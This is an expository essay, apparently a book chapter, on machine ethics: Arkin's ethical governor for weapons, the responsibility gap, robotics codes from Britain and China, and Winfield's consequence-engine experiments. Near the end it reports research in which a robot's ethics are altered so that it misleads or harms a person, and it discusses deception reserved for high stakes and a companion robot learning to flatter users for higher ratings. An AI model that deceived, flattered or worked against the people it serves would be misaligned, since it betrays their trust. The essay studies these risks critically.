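The governor's first condition is that the robot has identified its target. Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who became a leading critic of autonomous weapons, made this one of his main points of attack. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and Sharkey argued that robots could not do this. International law largely defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer no features to look for. Insurgents often wear no uniform, so soldiers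 have to infer people's intentions from their behaviour. Sharkey thought a robot would need common sense and an understanding of other people to do this, as well as better cameras.

He also argued that robots could not judge proportionality, the requirement that harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. He distinguished the easy problem of choosing the weapon and aim that do the least harm from the hard problem of deciding whether the advantage justifies any civilian deaths at all. The convoy simulation supports his argument, because it addresses the easy problem by searching for a release position but settles the hard one with a table of invented values.

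Arkin conceded much of this. In Zyga's *How to make ethical robots* (2012), he said one challenge was telling combatants from noncombatants. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he added recognising fighters who are wounded or have surrendered. But he saw no fundamental scientific barrier to solving such problems. He proposed using the robots only in narrow situations, alongside soldiers, and mainly in wars between states rather than against insurgents. If a robot could not distinguish civilians from combatants or judge proportionality, existing law would forbid its use.

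Image recognition has improved greatly since then, which weakens Sharkey's objection about sensors but does less to answer his objection about intentions. Restricting the robots to narrow situations is a good answer for a column of tanks in an empty desert, but it undercuts Arkin's case for building them. His survey evidence came from Iraq, where troops were fighting insurgents who lived among civilians, the kind of war he excluded.

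### The responsibility gap

Even a robot that recognised civilians well would sometimes kill them wrongly. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. He was concerned with machines that learn, because once a machine changes its behaviour after leaving the factory, its makers and operators can no longer predict what it will do. He thought it unjust to blame people for what they could not control.

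The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this kind of argument to weapons in a paper called "Killer Robots". He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for wrongful deaths. He considered three candidates:

- The programmers may have warned that the robot could make mistakes, and they cannot foresee every choice that an autonomous machine will make.
- The commander sent the robot into battle but did not control its choice of target.
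- The robot made the choice, but nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

Sparrow concluded that using such robots would be wrong. His argument doesn't depend on how often the robots make mistakes, so Arkin could not answer it by showing that they kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, replied that armies already use weapons with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun that defends ships, and that most people don't consider them unethical. In their design, the robot's ethical components also use written rules that people can inspect and that don't change during a mission, rather than the kind of learning that worried Matthias.

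Their main answer was a program called the responsibility adviser, which records who accepts responsibility before a mission begins. It first checks that the operator has authorisation and when they were trained. The operator then selects a mission and accepts its obligations one at a time, with case studies from the news to explain them. Next, the program presents any prohibitions that have changed since the training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

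In this design, one person can stop an attack at once, but it takes two people with separate codes to permit an attack that the governor has blocked. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues added that it might be wiser to leave out the power to permit a blocked attack, so that the robot could err only by not firing.

To test whether the adviser displayed the right rules, an experimenter played an inexperienced user on two missions, one based on the funeral and the other on a video in which a helicopter crew received an order to kill a wounded man. The program showed the relevant obligations and prohibitions both times. The test did not establish whether seeing them would make operators more careful. There is reason to doubt it, since people often accept the terms of a new phone without reading them.

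The adviser makes it harder for an operator to claim ignorance of the rules. An operator who knows that a robot sometimes mistakes farm trucks for army trucks and still sends it to a farming area can fairly be held responsible for the result. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody could have expected the mistake. Arkin and colleagues excluded learning from the ethical rules but not from the software that identifies targets, and modern image recognition relies on trained networks whose errors are hard to predict. Matthias's problem therefore still applies to the governor's first condition.

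Others have proposed ways to fill the gap without finding someone who was in full control. Matthias suggested insurance, so that everyone involved would share the cost of harm. Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini pointed out that the law can hold parents responsible for damage their children do, even when the parents did not directly cause it. These ideas work well for compensation but are less help with a war crime, where the victims' families may want someone to stand trial.

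### From the battlefield to the sickroom

Arkin always meant the governor to have uses outside war. With Jaeeun Shim and other colleagues, he later adapted it for people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can stiffen the facial muscles, so a patient who is grateful or upset looks indifferent. A caregiver may misread this and begin to treat the patient coldly, and both can lose dignity as the relationship gets worse.

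The researchers proposed a robot that sits with the two people and steps in when the interaction goes wrong, for example when one of them becomes angry. They called its ethical component an intervening ethical governor. Unlike the military version, which stops a robot from acting, it can require the robot to act. If a nurse began shouting at the woman who refused her tablets, the robot might ask them both to calm down.

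The group evaluated the design by building a working version and asking older people for their reactions to staged scenes. This is a reasonable test of whether people would accept such interruptions, but it cannot establish that the robot protects anyone's dignity at home, where a caregiver might resent the correction and take it out on the patient later. Dignity is also harder to detect than a hospital on a map, because a raised voice may be an insult in one family and ordinary conversation in another.

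### Rules for autonomous weapons

Arkin's military governor ran only in simulation. In the conclusion of his 2007 report, which Schneier reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), Arkin called its steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Meanwhile, others were asking whether such weapons should be allowed at all. The 2010 British principles for robotics ruled out robots designed mainly to kill, except for national security. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the US Department of Defense issued a directive restricting their development and use. In April 2013, Christof Heyns, a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium.

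Arkin supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, and said he would accept a ban if international society wanted one. But he thought a ban would be premature, because research might show that the robots protected civilians. He also thought it would probably be unenforceable, and noted that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139 without much success.

UN talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014, and in November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules. If the rules require a person to approve every attack, they will rule out the robots Arkin had in mind, however few civilians those robots might kill. If the rules set standards for distinguishing civilians and limiting harm, the robots' makers could try to meet them. Governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States has preferred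 nonbinding measures, and Russia has also resisted binding ones.

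## Rules for the people who make and use robots

An agreement on autonomous weapons would bind governments and armies, not the weapons. Several groups have taken the same approach to robots in homes, hospitals and streets. They tell people how to design, sell and use robots, rather than giving robots rules to reason with.

The European roboethics roadmap of 2006 was an early example, though it was more a survey of problems than a code. In it, Gianmarco Veruggio and his colleagues listed the ethical and social problems that each kind of robot then being developed might cause.

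South Korea's government announced in March 2007 that it would write a robot ethics charter that year. It appointed a five-member panel that included a science fiction writer. The government wanted the charter to keep people in control of robots, protect the data robots collect and prevent illegal uses. An official on the project worried that some people would treat androids as wives and others would become addicted to them. A draft followed, and a 2008 law on intelligent robots allowed the government to issue a charter, but the draft apparently never took effect.

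### Murphy and Woods's three laws

In 2009, Robin Murphy, a rescue roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, who studies accidents in complex systems at Ohio State University, wrote a replacement for Asimov's laws. They thought the laws shaped what the public expected of robots, although no robot of the time could reliably recognise a person, let alone work out what that person intended. They objected more strongly that the First Law makes the robot responsible for safety. After a real accident, investigators look for whoever set the robot up wrongly or failed to stop it, and the legal system treats the robot as a product. Asimov's laws therefore leave out operational morality, the good conduct that depends on designers and users.

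Murphy and Woods replace the First Law with a duty on people, who may not deploy a robot unless it and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. As a warning, they cite a Carnegie Mellon University team that set out in 1995 to cross the United States in a self-driving car. The team hadn't obtained all the permissions it needed, and the trip stopped in Kansas. Murphy and Woods blame a culture in some research groups of preferring to ask for forgiveness afterwards rather than permission first.

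Permits are only the minimum. Every mobile robot eventually loses its radio link, so a designer can't excuse an accident by saying that nobody could have predicted that particular loss. Murphy and Woods wanted robots to stop or return home when they lose the link, and to carry a recorder, like an aircraft's, so that investigators can learn what the robot was doing. They suggested that developers imagine experts writing about their robot after an accident, and ask what those experts would conclude about the developers' professionalism.

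Asimov's Second Law makes a robot obey any human. Under Murphy and Woods's version, the robot responds in a way that suits the person's role. It might ignore a hacker, or tell someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the order. This would have protected Andrew, the robot in "The Bicentennial Man", from the strangers who ordered him to take himself apart. It would also help a care robot whose patient refuses her tablets because her daughter has phoned to say that the doctor changed the prescription. The daughter can't change the prescription, but her news is a good reason to check with the doctor before urging the patient to take the tablets.

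The robot first has to know who is speaking, and people can lie about who they are. It should obey some commands no matter who gives them. If a visitor shouts at a robot to stop because there is a child behind it, the robot should stop at once and check her authority later.

The new Third Law gives a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand control smoothly to someone else. Bomb-disposal robots show why a robot might need this autonomy. The person driving one works from a distance, with a poor display and a delay, and is often tired or under stress. The robot has no reflexes to protect it when something suddenly goes wrong. Murphy and Woods compared this to an astronaut who has to ask mission control for permission to duck. Software that stops a remotely driven robot from hitting obstacles had existed since the 1960s, but it needed extra sensors, and customers tended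 to be too confident to pay for them.

The condition about handing over control covers the failure in "Runaround". Speedy protected itself from the gas and then circled for hours, while Powell and Donovan, who depended on it, had no idea what was wrong. Designers who followed the new law would have made it report the danger and let them decide. Handing over control doesn't always mean that a person makes the final decision, because people are too slow in some emergencies. Pilots, for example, can't override some of the software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits.

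Only the first of these laws is addressed to people, but the other two make sense as requirements for designers. The weak point is the phrase "highest standards", because standards for robots among the public hardly existed yet. The international safety standard for personal care robots was not published until 2014.

### The five British principles

In September 2010, two British research councils, the EPSRC for engineering and physical sciences and the AHRC for arts and humanities, held a retreat on robotics. Fourteen people from technology, law, industry, the arts and social science drafted five principles there, and the EPSRC published them online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, reprint them with a commentary on each:

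1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents. As far as practicable, they should design and operate robots to comply with existing laws and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should design them by processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Nobody should design them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and it should be clear that they are machines.
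5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group described these as rules for "robotics (not robots)". They thought Asimov's laws couldn't work in practice, since no robot could know every way a person might come to harm. They also thought a real law has to apply to the people who design and use robots, rather than to the robots. The group included Joanna Bryson, who had argued that robots should be owned servants.

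The first principle treats robots like other tools that can hurt people. Farmers shoot pests with guns, and a knife can spread butter or stab someone, so most societies control such things without banning them. The group accepted that an inventive user could use almost any robot for violence. They therefore restricted what people may design. This would limit what companies could sell, but the group thought the public wouldn't otherwise accept robots as safe.

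The commentary on the second principle gives the example of a robot that looks after a vulnerable person, records her day and night and sends the data to a hospital. This could be medically useful, but it has to be balanced against her privacy and her right to control her own life, which includes refusing treatment. The group wanted to remind designers, who aren't lawyers, that doing a job as well as possible sometimes conflicts with people's rights. If the robot films the woman refusing her tablets, the recording may help her doctor understand why, but the robot's makers still have to decide how long to keep it and whether she can switch the camera off.

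The principle also gives users and owners some of the responsibility. Designers should think ahead about robots that learn, but users can make a robot do things its designers never foresaw. Sometimes an owner has to supervise the user, as when a parent buys a robot for a child.

The third principle, the least novel, was that robots should have to pass safety tests before anyone could buy one, as household appliances and children's toys already do. The group also wanted robots to be protected against hacking, which they knew worried the public.

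Boden and colleagues found the fourth principle the hardest to express. They wanted people who couldn't keep a pet to be able to enjoy a robot one, and they thought it acceptable, sometimes desirable, for a robot to seem to have real intelligence. But once someone was attached to the robot, its manufacturer could claim that it had needs or desires that cost money. They proposed letting users "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, to find out what the robot really is and perhaps what its maker built it to do.

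The fifth principle follows from the second. If a robot knocks someone over in the street, the injured person may not know whom to ask for compensation. Britain registers the person responsible for each car but not for each cat, and the group thought robots should be treated more like cars. A register would give the injured person someone to contact, though it wouldn't settle who was at fault, since a designer and a user who modified the robot might share the blame.

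### A deleted clause on self-defence

An earlier version of the principles protected the right of manufacturers and owners to build "self defence" into a robot, but the group deleted the phrase. An owner may want to protect an expensive machine from thieves and vandals, but according to the commentary, human safety comes first, so nobody should arm a robot to protect itself, for example with a built-in taser.

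This goes further than existing law. The group explained that the legal question would be whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault without a reasonable excuse. A delivery robot could still sound an alarm, film a thief or drive away. Asimov's Third Law also ranks a robot's survival below human safety, but the robot must work out in each case whether protecting itself would hurt someone. The British group made that decision in advance by not allowing the robot to carry the weapon.

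However, deleting a permission does not create a prohibition, and the ban on arming robots appears only in the commentary. The published third principle requires safety in general terms, and a company selling a guard robot with a taser could argue that the device was safe and that the robot's main purpose was to patrol, not to harm anyone.

### National security and robots that learn

The exception in the first principle is its most obvious weakness. Noel Sharkey, who doubted that robots could distinguish civilians from combatants, has campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons. For anyone who holds that position, the exception lifts the rule where it is most needed, because armies are the main customers for robots built to kill.

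In its defence, the group was writing about robots in civil society, and its other principles have no such exception. A person would still be responsible for what an armed robot did, and the robot's users would still have to comply with the law, including the laws of war. So the principles don't let armies do as they like, but people who think the weapons should not exist could still object to the exception.

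The boundary is also unclear outside war. In July 2016, police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and killed a gunman who had shot five officers dead. The robot's makers had followed the first principle, since they had not designed it as a weapon. The police arguably had too, because the principle restricts only how robots are designed and leaves their use to existing law.

Another objection is to the claim that robots are simply tools. Unlike a hammer, a robot that learns may change its behaviour after it is sold, which is how Matthias's responsibility gap arises. Tony Prescott, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, accepted in 2017 that most robots were still little more than tools, but he expected new kinds of machine with some of the psychological capacities that people associate with living things. He thought the principles should not rule out such machines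 by definition.

The British group held that one or more people would always be legally and morally responsible for a robot. The legal part of this holds up even if the critics are right that robots are not just tools. A dog learns, has a mind of its own and is not a tool, yet the law can make its owner pay for a bite. Lawmakers can make people liable for robots in the same way.

The moral half of the claim is too strong. If a robot learns something nobody could have expected and hurts someone, the principles help determine who should pay compensation, but it doesn't follow that anyone did wrong. The word "tool" can also mislead designers about how people will react to their product. People rarely become attached to tools such as drills, but they do become attached to robots, which is why the fourth principle exists.

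### The British standard

The principles had no legal force, and the group described them as a living document meant to inform debate. According to Boden and colleagues, the British Standards Institution incorporated them in 2016 into BS 8611, its guide to the ethical design and application of robots.

Safety engineers list a machine's hazards, such as a blade or a hot surface, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reduce the risk. BS 8611 adapts this method to ethical hazards, which include deception, loss of privacy and overdependence on the robot. For the medicine robot, one hazard might be that the woman mistakes its reminders for doctor's orders. The maker could then change the wording and test whether patients understand that they can refuse.

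The method in BS 8611 gives engineers a familiar way to work through the principles, and it means somebody has to write down the problem before the robot goes on sale. These risks are harder to estimate than physical ones. Engineers can measure the force that breaks a finger, but nobody has a comparable figure for how much dependence on a robot is too much. The British Standards Institution published a revised edition in 2023, but it is still only guidance, so a maker can ignore it without breaking the law.

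### China's guidelines for researchers

China took up many of the same questions in late 2026, when humanoid robots were moving into home care, childcare and public services. On 30 November, its Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots, written by a subcommittee of the national science and technology ethics committee. People's Daily notes that the guidelines are for researchers' reference, so they are advisory, like the British principles.

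The guidelines' five general principles cover human well-being, safety under human oversight, privacy, fairness, and responsibility. One clause forbids harm to human life, much like the first half of Asimov's First Law, but it applies to researchers.

Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) describes guidelines under which an intelligent robot should carry a prominent mark identifying it as one. It must not conceal that it isn't human, or imitate a person so closely that someone could mistake it for one. Developers also have to provide a way for people to take over from the robot and to pause, adjust or end what it is doing.

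Stricter requirements apply to two kinds of research. The first involves children, older people, people with disabilities, or robots meant for emotional interaction and long-term companionship. Developers of companion robots should assess whether users will become attached or dependent, or find it hard to stop. They should provide ways to end both an interaction and the relationship. The most specific rule, in Xinhua's Chinese report, is that developers may not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment.

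The second kind involves robots that act with a high degree of autonomy, such as those that keep learning. Their developers should consider how the learning affects people's ability to supervise the robot, and specify which decisions need a person's confirmation. They should reassess the risks after a major update, a new function or a move to a new setting. This is a more practical answer to Matthias than calling the robot a tool. It can keep developers from relying on an outdated risk assessment, though it can't make a learning robot predictable.

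Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, told Science and Technology Daily that robots need their own rules because their mistakes may be physical actions that nobody can reverse, whereas engineers can sometimes undo a program's mistake. In the same article, Li Tao, a researcher at Nankai University, described oversight as a real ability to understand, judge and intervene. A stop button alone doesn't meet this standard, because a carer watching ten robots could intervene but couldn't understand or judge their actions if she had no idea what each was about to do.

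### The planned standard for humanoids

Two days later, on 2 December, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. Unlike the guidelines and BS 8611, it would be mandatory. Chinese law forbids companies from making, selling or importing products that fail a mandatory standard.

Xinhua lists its main requirements for how humanoids deal with people:

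- While switched on, a robot must keep reminding people that it is a robot.
- It must limit "excessive" emotional companionship and may not lead users into emotional dependence.
- A user must actively confirm any intimate physical contact.
- One press must be enough to switch off the robot's emotional mode.
- Every robot must have a unique identifying code that nobody can alter.

The planned rules on data cover the robot's whole life. It would have to get informed consent before collecting data, protect people automatically in private settings, encrypt biometric data such as faces, and delete stored data within set periods. The rules would also require any remaining data to be permanently destroyed when the owner scraps the robot. The British commentary had only called for limits on storage and suggested adding off-switches.

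In *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, Stan (2026) reports that the ministry sees "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" as a threat to dignity. The ministry considers existing standards inadequate because they don't cover humanlike interaction and simulated emotion. Three large Chinese robot makers, UBTech, Unitree and Agibot, are helping to draft the new standard. They know what is technically possible, but they also have an interest in how strictly the standard defines words like "excessive".

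The standard is at an early stage. The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) refers to draft rules released on 2 November, but Xinhua's report is from 2 December and describes a plan to write the standard. From 3 to 9 December, the public can comment on this plan and on plans for eight other humanoid standards, which cover matters such as electrical safety, chargers and data recording. As of 5 December 2026, no maker has to follow the ethical requirements, and they could change before the standard takes effect.

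### Questions the British group left open

The British commentary on principles 4 and 5 ends with questions about whether every robot should have a visible bar code, whether owners should be able to look up what a robot does, and whether a register should cover all robots or only those whose ownership isn't obvious. The Chinese measures answer some of these questions.

| British question | Chinese answer | What remains open |
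|---|---|---|
| Should every robot have a visible mark? | Yes, under the guidelines. Humanoids would also have to keep reminding people what they are. | What form the reminder takes |
| Should users be able to look up what a robot was made to do? | The identity rules cover only what kind of thing it is. | Whether users can learn its purpose |
| Should all robots be traceable, or only some? | Every humanoid would have a code that nobody can alter. | Who keeps the records and who may search them |
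| How should people share responsibility? | The standard would set duties for developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers. | How to divide the blame when several of them fail |

The Chinese plan is firmer on traceability than the British one because it covers every humanoid. But a code is useful to an injured person only if she can read it and connect it with a name. A car has a number plate, which a witness can write down, and a longer number stamped on the body, which is mainly useful to the police and mechanics. If a humanoid's code exists only in its software, it will help investigators more than it helps a parent whose child the robot has knocked over. The register need not be open to everyone. In Britain, someone who wants the name of a car's keeper has to give a good reason, which protects drivers from strangers who note down their plates.

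The answer on how robots should identify themselves is also incomplete. A spoken reminder every few minutes would annoy most people and might frighten someone with dementia, who might not understand a coloured light either. Some home robots let a remote worker take control when the robot gets stuck. The owner would then want to know that a person was looking through the cameras, and a reminder that the machine is a robot would mislead them.

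### Attachment without a false belief

Telling people that they are dealing with a machine prevents one kind of deception. Gao Xuesong, a researcher quoted by Science and Technology Daily, rightly argued that people can decide how to treat a robot only once they know it is one. But few people will mistake a plastic humanoid for a person, and they are more likely to have false beliefs about its feelings. A widower may know that his companion is a robot and still think that it is fond of him, or that it will be lonely if he goes to stay with his son.

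The less formal wording of the fourth British principle covers this case, because it rules out using "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable people. It is less clear whether the principle covers a well-meant illusion. Suppose the care robot tells the woman that it will be sad if she doesn't take her tablets. This is hard to call exploitation, because nobody makes money from it and the tablets may do her good. But it still bypasses her decision by appealing to a feeling that the robot doesn't have. The Chinese guidelines cover this case better, since they require developers of robots for older people to prevent emotional manipulation and improper inducement, whoever benefits.

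People can also become dependent without believing anything false. The widower may understand exactly how the robot works and still stop seeing his friends because the robot is easier company. The guidelines ban optimising for attachment to address this problem. The ban is more precise than one on "excessive" companionship, because an inspector could examine how a company trains its robots and which figures its managers track. But a company could follow the rule and still make people dependent without intending to. If it trains a robot to earn high ratings from users, the robot may learn to flatter them or claim to have missed them because this raises its ratings. The guidelines' separate requirement to assess dependence is therefore as important as the ban, provided that someone acts on the results.

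The switch for emotional mode has a similar limit, because the people most attached to a robot are the least likely to use it. If a relative uses it for them, the sudden change may hurt. When the company behind the companion chatbot Replika removed its erotic role-play in 2023, some users described the change as losing a partner. Making a robot gradually less affectionate over several weeks might be kinder than ending its affectionate behavior all at once. The guidelines require a way to end the relationship, and a gradual change would be compatible with that.

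Requiring consent to intimate contact raises a practical problem in care work. Asking before washing a patient or lifting her out of bed is polite and helps protect her, but a patient with severe dementia may be unable to confirm anything. A rule that requires her own confirmation every time could leave her unwashed. If a relative or nurse can confirm for her, the standard will have to specify when, and what the robot should do if she pushes its hand away.

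## Winfield's robots that predict the consequences of their actions

Under the codes for makers and users, people should think about harm before a robot goes on sale. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, wanted robots to estimate harm while they are running. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small robot a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself and its surroundings in which it tries out each possible next action before it moves. Together with a rule for comparing the results, this simulation meets Gips's four requirements for a consequentialist robot, but only in a simple environment containing little more than a hole in the floor.

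### How the robot chooses an action

Suppose a robot and a woman are both heading for a hole, and she hasn't seen it. The robot can turn left, go straight, turn right or stand still. The engine simulates each action together with the woman's likely path, and the robot scores the danger to each of them. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a slow collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman | Predicted result |
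|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | She falls in |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | They collide before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | She falls in |

The selection rule is short:

- If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot may take any action that is safe for itself.
- Otherwise, it may take only the actions that leave the human least unsafe.

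Here the woman's scores differ, so the only acceptable action is to turn right, and the robot bumps into her to keep her out of the hole. If she were not near the hole, every action would score 0 for her, and the robot could turn left or stand still.

Winfield and his colleagues noticed that this rule resembles Asimov's First Law with its inaction clause, because the robot avoids hitting people unless a collision prevents something worse. They did not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical. The rule puts the human's safety first, however small the benefit, so the robot would have to fall into the hole if that would spare the woman a bump. The rule also considers only danger, so the robot would treat a woman who meant to climb down and mend a pipe the same as one looking at her phone.

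The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and, as Robohub explains, restricts the controller's actions instead of commanding them. This makes it a kind of governor, like Arkin's. It can still make the robot rescue the human, because moving towards the human is one of the simulated actions and the engine can rule out all the others.

### The hole experiments

The team used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The "hole" was a virtual 60-centimetre square. One robot, called A after Asimov, had the consequence engine. Another, called H, represented a human. H drove straight ahead and swerved to avoid obstacles, but had no information about the hole. A could therefore rescue H by driving close enough to make it swerve.

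Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 places A could go, looking ten seconds ahead. The program scored each place instead of applying the written rule directly. Places nearer A's goal scored higher, and when H was in danger, the program added a larger score that favoured moving towards H. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the team chose the weights so that the summed scores gave the human the same priority as the rule did.

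| Trial | Number of runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | Not reported | A avoided the hole every time |
| A and one H | Not reported | A rescued H every time |
| A and two Hs | 33 | A rescued both in 3 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14 |

Winfield (2014) recalled in a blog post that after the first two trials the team wanted to report more than "we built it and it works just fine", so they added a second H, placed so that A would detect both dangers at about the same time. In 58% of these runs, A rescued at least one robot, but it rescued only 22 of the 66 robots in danger overall.

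### Why the robot dithered

A usually had time to save one of the two robots. In the runs where it saved neither, the videos showed that it started towards one, then turned towards the other, and lost too much time to reach either. Winfield called this dithering.

It happened because the engine kept no record of its last choice and started afresh every half second from the robots' current positions. This is normally an advantage, since each new prediction corrects errors in the one before. But when two robots are in almost equal danger, a tiny movement can reverse the engine's choice. Like Speedy in "Runaround", A was caught between two equal pulls. The successful runs depended on chance, because small differences in the robots' starting times and positions sometimes made one robot's danger appear first. In three runs, A saved that robot quickly enough to reach the other one too.

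The team deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethicists should decide whom to save. That is a good reason not to program a preference, such as for children over adults, but not to let the robot dither. A robot that tossed a coin and kept to the result would favour nobody, and it would probably have saved at least one H in every run. Each H would then have had at least an even chance of rescue instead of about one in three.

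A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov's later robots, which choose at random between equal harms, also keep to their choice. They have to, because a robot that chose again at random every half second would dither just as badly.

A later design, described in Vanderelst and Winfield's *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017), made the robot less likely to switch. Its ethical component imposed an action only if that action's score beat the next best by at least 0.2, so small fluctuations no longer changed what the robot did. But the experiments had only one "human", so they did not test whether this would have solved the problem of the two Hs. Taken literally, the rule could make that problem worse. If two rescues had equal scores, neither would have the required margin, and a robot that had not yet started towards either might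 carry on with its own errand.

### Asimov's laws on humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield built this version on Nao, the humanoid robot the Andersons had also used. As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes, the e-puck engine tested every point on a grid, while the Nao engine tested a small sample. It considered two marked positions in the arena and, if the "human" was walking, three points on its path where the robot might intercept it.

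In four experiments, Vanderelst and Winfield tested whether the robot would follow the Three Laws in the right order:

- With no order and nobody in danger, it turned away from a dangerous position and went to the safe one.
- When the "human" ordered it to the dangerous position, it went there.
- When the "human" walked towards danger, it stepped in the way, although this brought it closer to the danger than the "human" got.
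- When it had an order to go elsewhere and the "human" was walking towards danger, it intercepted the "human" first and then obeyed.

The robot succeeded under favourable conditions. It could walk at 8 centimetres a second, while the "human" was another Nao that walked at about 3 centimetres a second and stopped whenever the robot came within half a metre. A real person walks at more than a metre a second and can step around a robot 60 centimetres tall.

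### How a helper became a competitor or an aggressor

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) then asked how hard it would be to make such a robot behave badly. They imagined a robot called Walter that helps a woman in a shell game, where she must guess which cup hides a ball. Walter has X-ray vision, so it can point to the correct cup.

In the laboratory version, two marked places on the floor served as buttons, and a Nao again stood in for the woman. Only the robot received the answer in advance. About once a second, it worked out from the "woman's" direction which button she was approaching. It then predicted the results of five actions: going to the left button, going to the right one, pointing to either, or doing nothing. It assumed she would always go where it pointed.

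The robot scored each predicted result by how far someone would end up from the wrong button. If that distance is *d* metres, the score is:

*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(–10(*d* – 0.25)))

The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button and almost 1 at a distance of a metre. The robot calculated one score for the woman, *q*ₕ, and one for itself, *q*ᵣ. A single line of code determined which it would maximise:

- The helper maximised *q*ₕ.
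- The competitor maximised *q*ᵣ.
- The aggressor maximised –*q*ₕ.

Suppose she is approaching the wrong button. *q*ₕ will be 0.08 if the robot does nothing and almost 1 if it points to the correct button, so the helper points. The aggressor scores the same predictions as –0.08 and almost –1, so it does nothing and lets her lose.

| Robot | She starts towards the right button | She starts towards the wrong button |
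|---|---|---|
| Helper | It does nothing and she wins | It points to the right one and she changes direction |
| Competitor | It goes to the right button and blocks her | It goes to the right button and she loses |
| Aggressor | It points to the wrong one and she changes direction | It does nothing and she loses |

Vanderelst and Winfield showed three runs of each combination. They called the result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming someone both require predicting what that person will do. They changed only the last of Gips's four requirements, the evaluation of results.

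The aggressor succeeded in large part because the stand-in followed every signal. A person who had lost money twice on Walter's advice would probably stop taking it. A deceptive robot would be harder to catch if it was usually helpful and misled the person only when the stakes were high, or if it looked after someone with poor memory.

### Whether this is a reason not to build ethical robots

Winfield became more pessimistic about these results over time. In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots*, he wrote that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks and that driverless cars might leave people no choice. In the 2016 version of their paper, Vanderelst and Winfield also supported building them, provided that laws prevented misuse. In the 2018 version, they concluded that even with strong governance, the danger that someone could corrupt a robot's ethics raised "serious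 doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. Both versions report the same experiments, so the change reflects a different judgment about security rather than new evidence from the robots.

Vanderelst and Winfield were most worried about hackers. They accepted that a criminal can also hack a robot without ethical rules, but argued that such a robot is much harder to turn into a weapon. In an explicitly ethical robot, a few rules control the behaviour, so an attacker has to change only those.

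This comparison is doubtful for driverless cars. A car with no ethical rules still has to predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid them. An attacker who could rewrite its software could use those predictions to hit them, so leaving out the ethics would remove little of the danger. The argument is stronger for a care robot. To help a woman decide about her tablets, the robot may need to model what she fears and whom she trusts. That information would be very useful to someone who wanted to manipulate her, and a simple tablet dispenser doesn't have it.

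In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues also list the risk that people will turn ethical machines into unethical ones. They still find good initial reasons to pursue machine ethics and treat the risks as something to manage.

### Protecting the rules

Vanderelst and Winfield considered that manufacturers, as well as hackers, might corrupt a robot. They compared manufacturers who exploit their own customers to Volkswagen, which cheated on diesel emissions tests. No technical measure can stop a manufacturer that controls the code, so Vanderelst and Winfield relied on the threat to its reputation and on standards such as BS 8611.

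A user or support engineer might also choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. Vanderelst and Winfield proposed building the ethical rules in permanently so neither could change them. But this would prevent legitimate changes too, such as a hospital updating its policy on when a robot should report a refusal.

They suggested protecting the rules from hackers by encrypting them or having the robot check them with a secure server. They doubted that either would stop a determined attacker, who could steal the keys. It is unclear what the robot should do if the check fails. In the 2016 paper it would shut down, which could leave a patient without help. In the 2018 paper it would carry on without its ethical rules, so an attacker might be able to stop it warning people just by cutting its connection to the server.

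Other proposals would make corruption easier to detect. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield and colleagues recommended that users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society examine a robot's ethical rules. Every ethical decision would go into a log, and people would review every entry during a probationary period. This review would probably catch the aggressor in the button experiment quickly, but not a manufacturer that waited until probation ended to change the code in an update.

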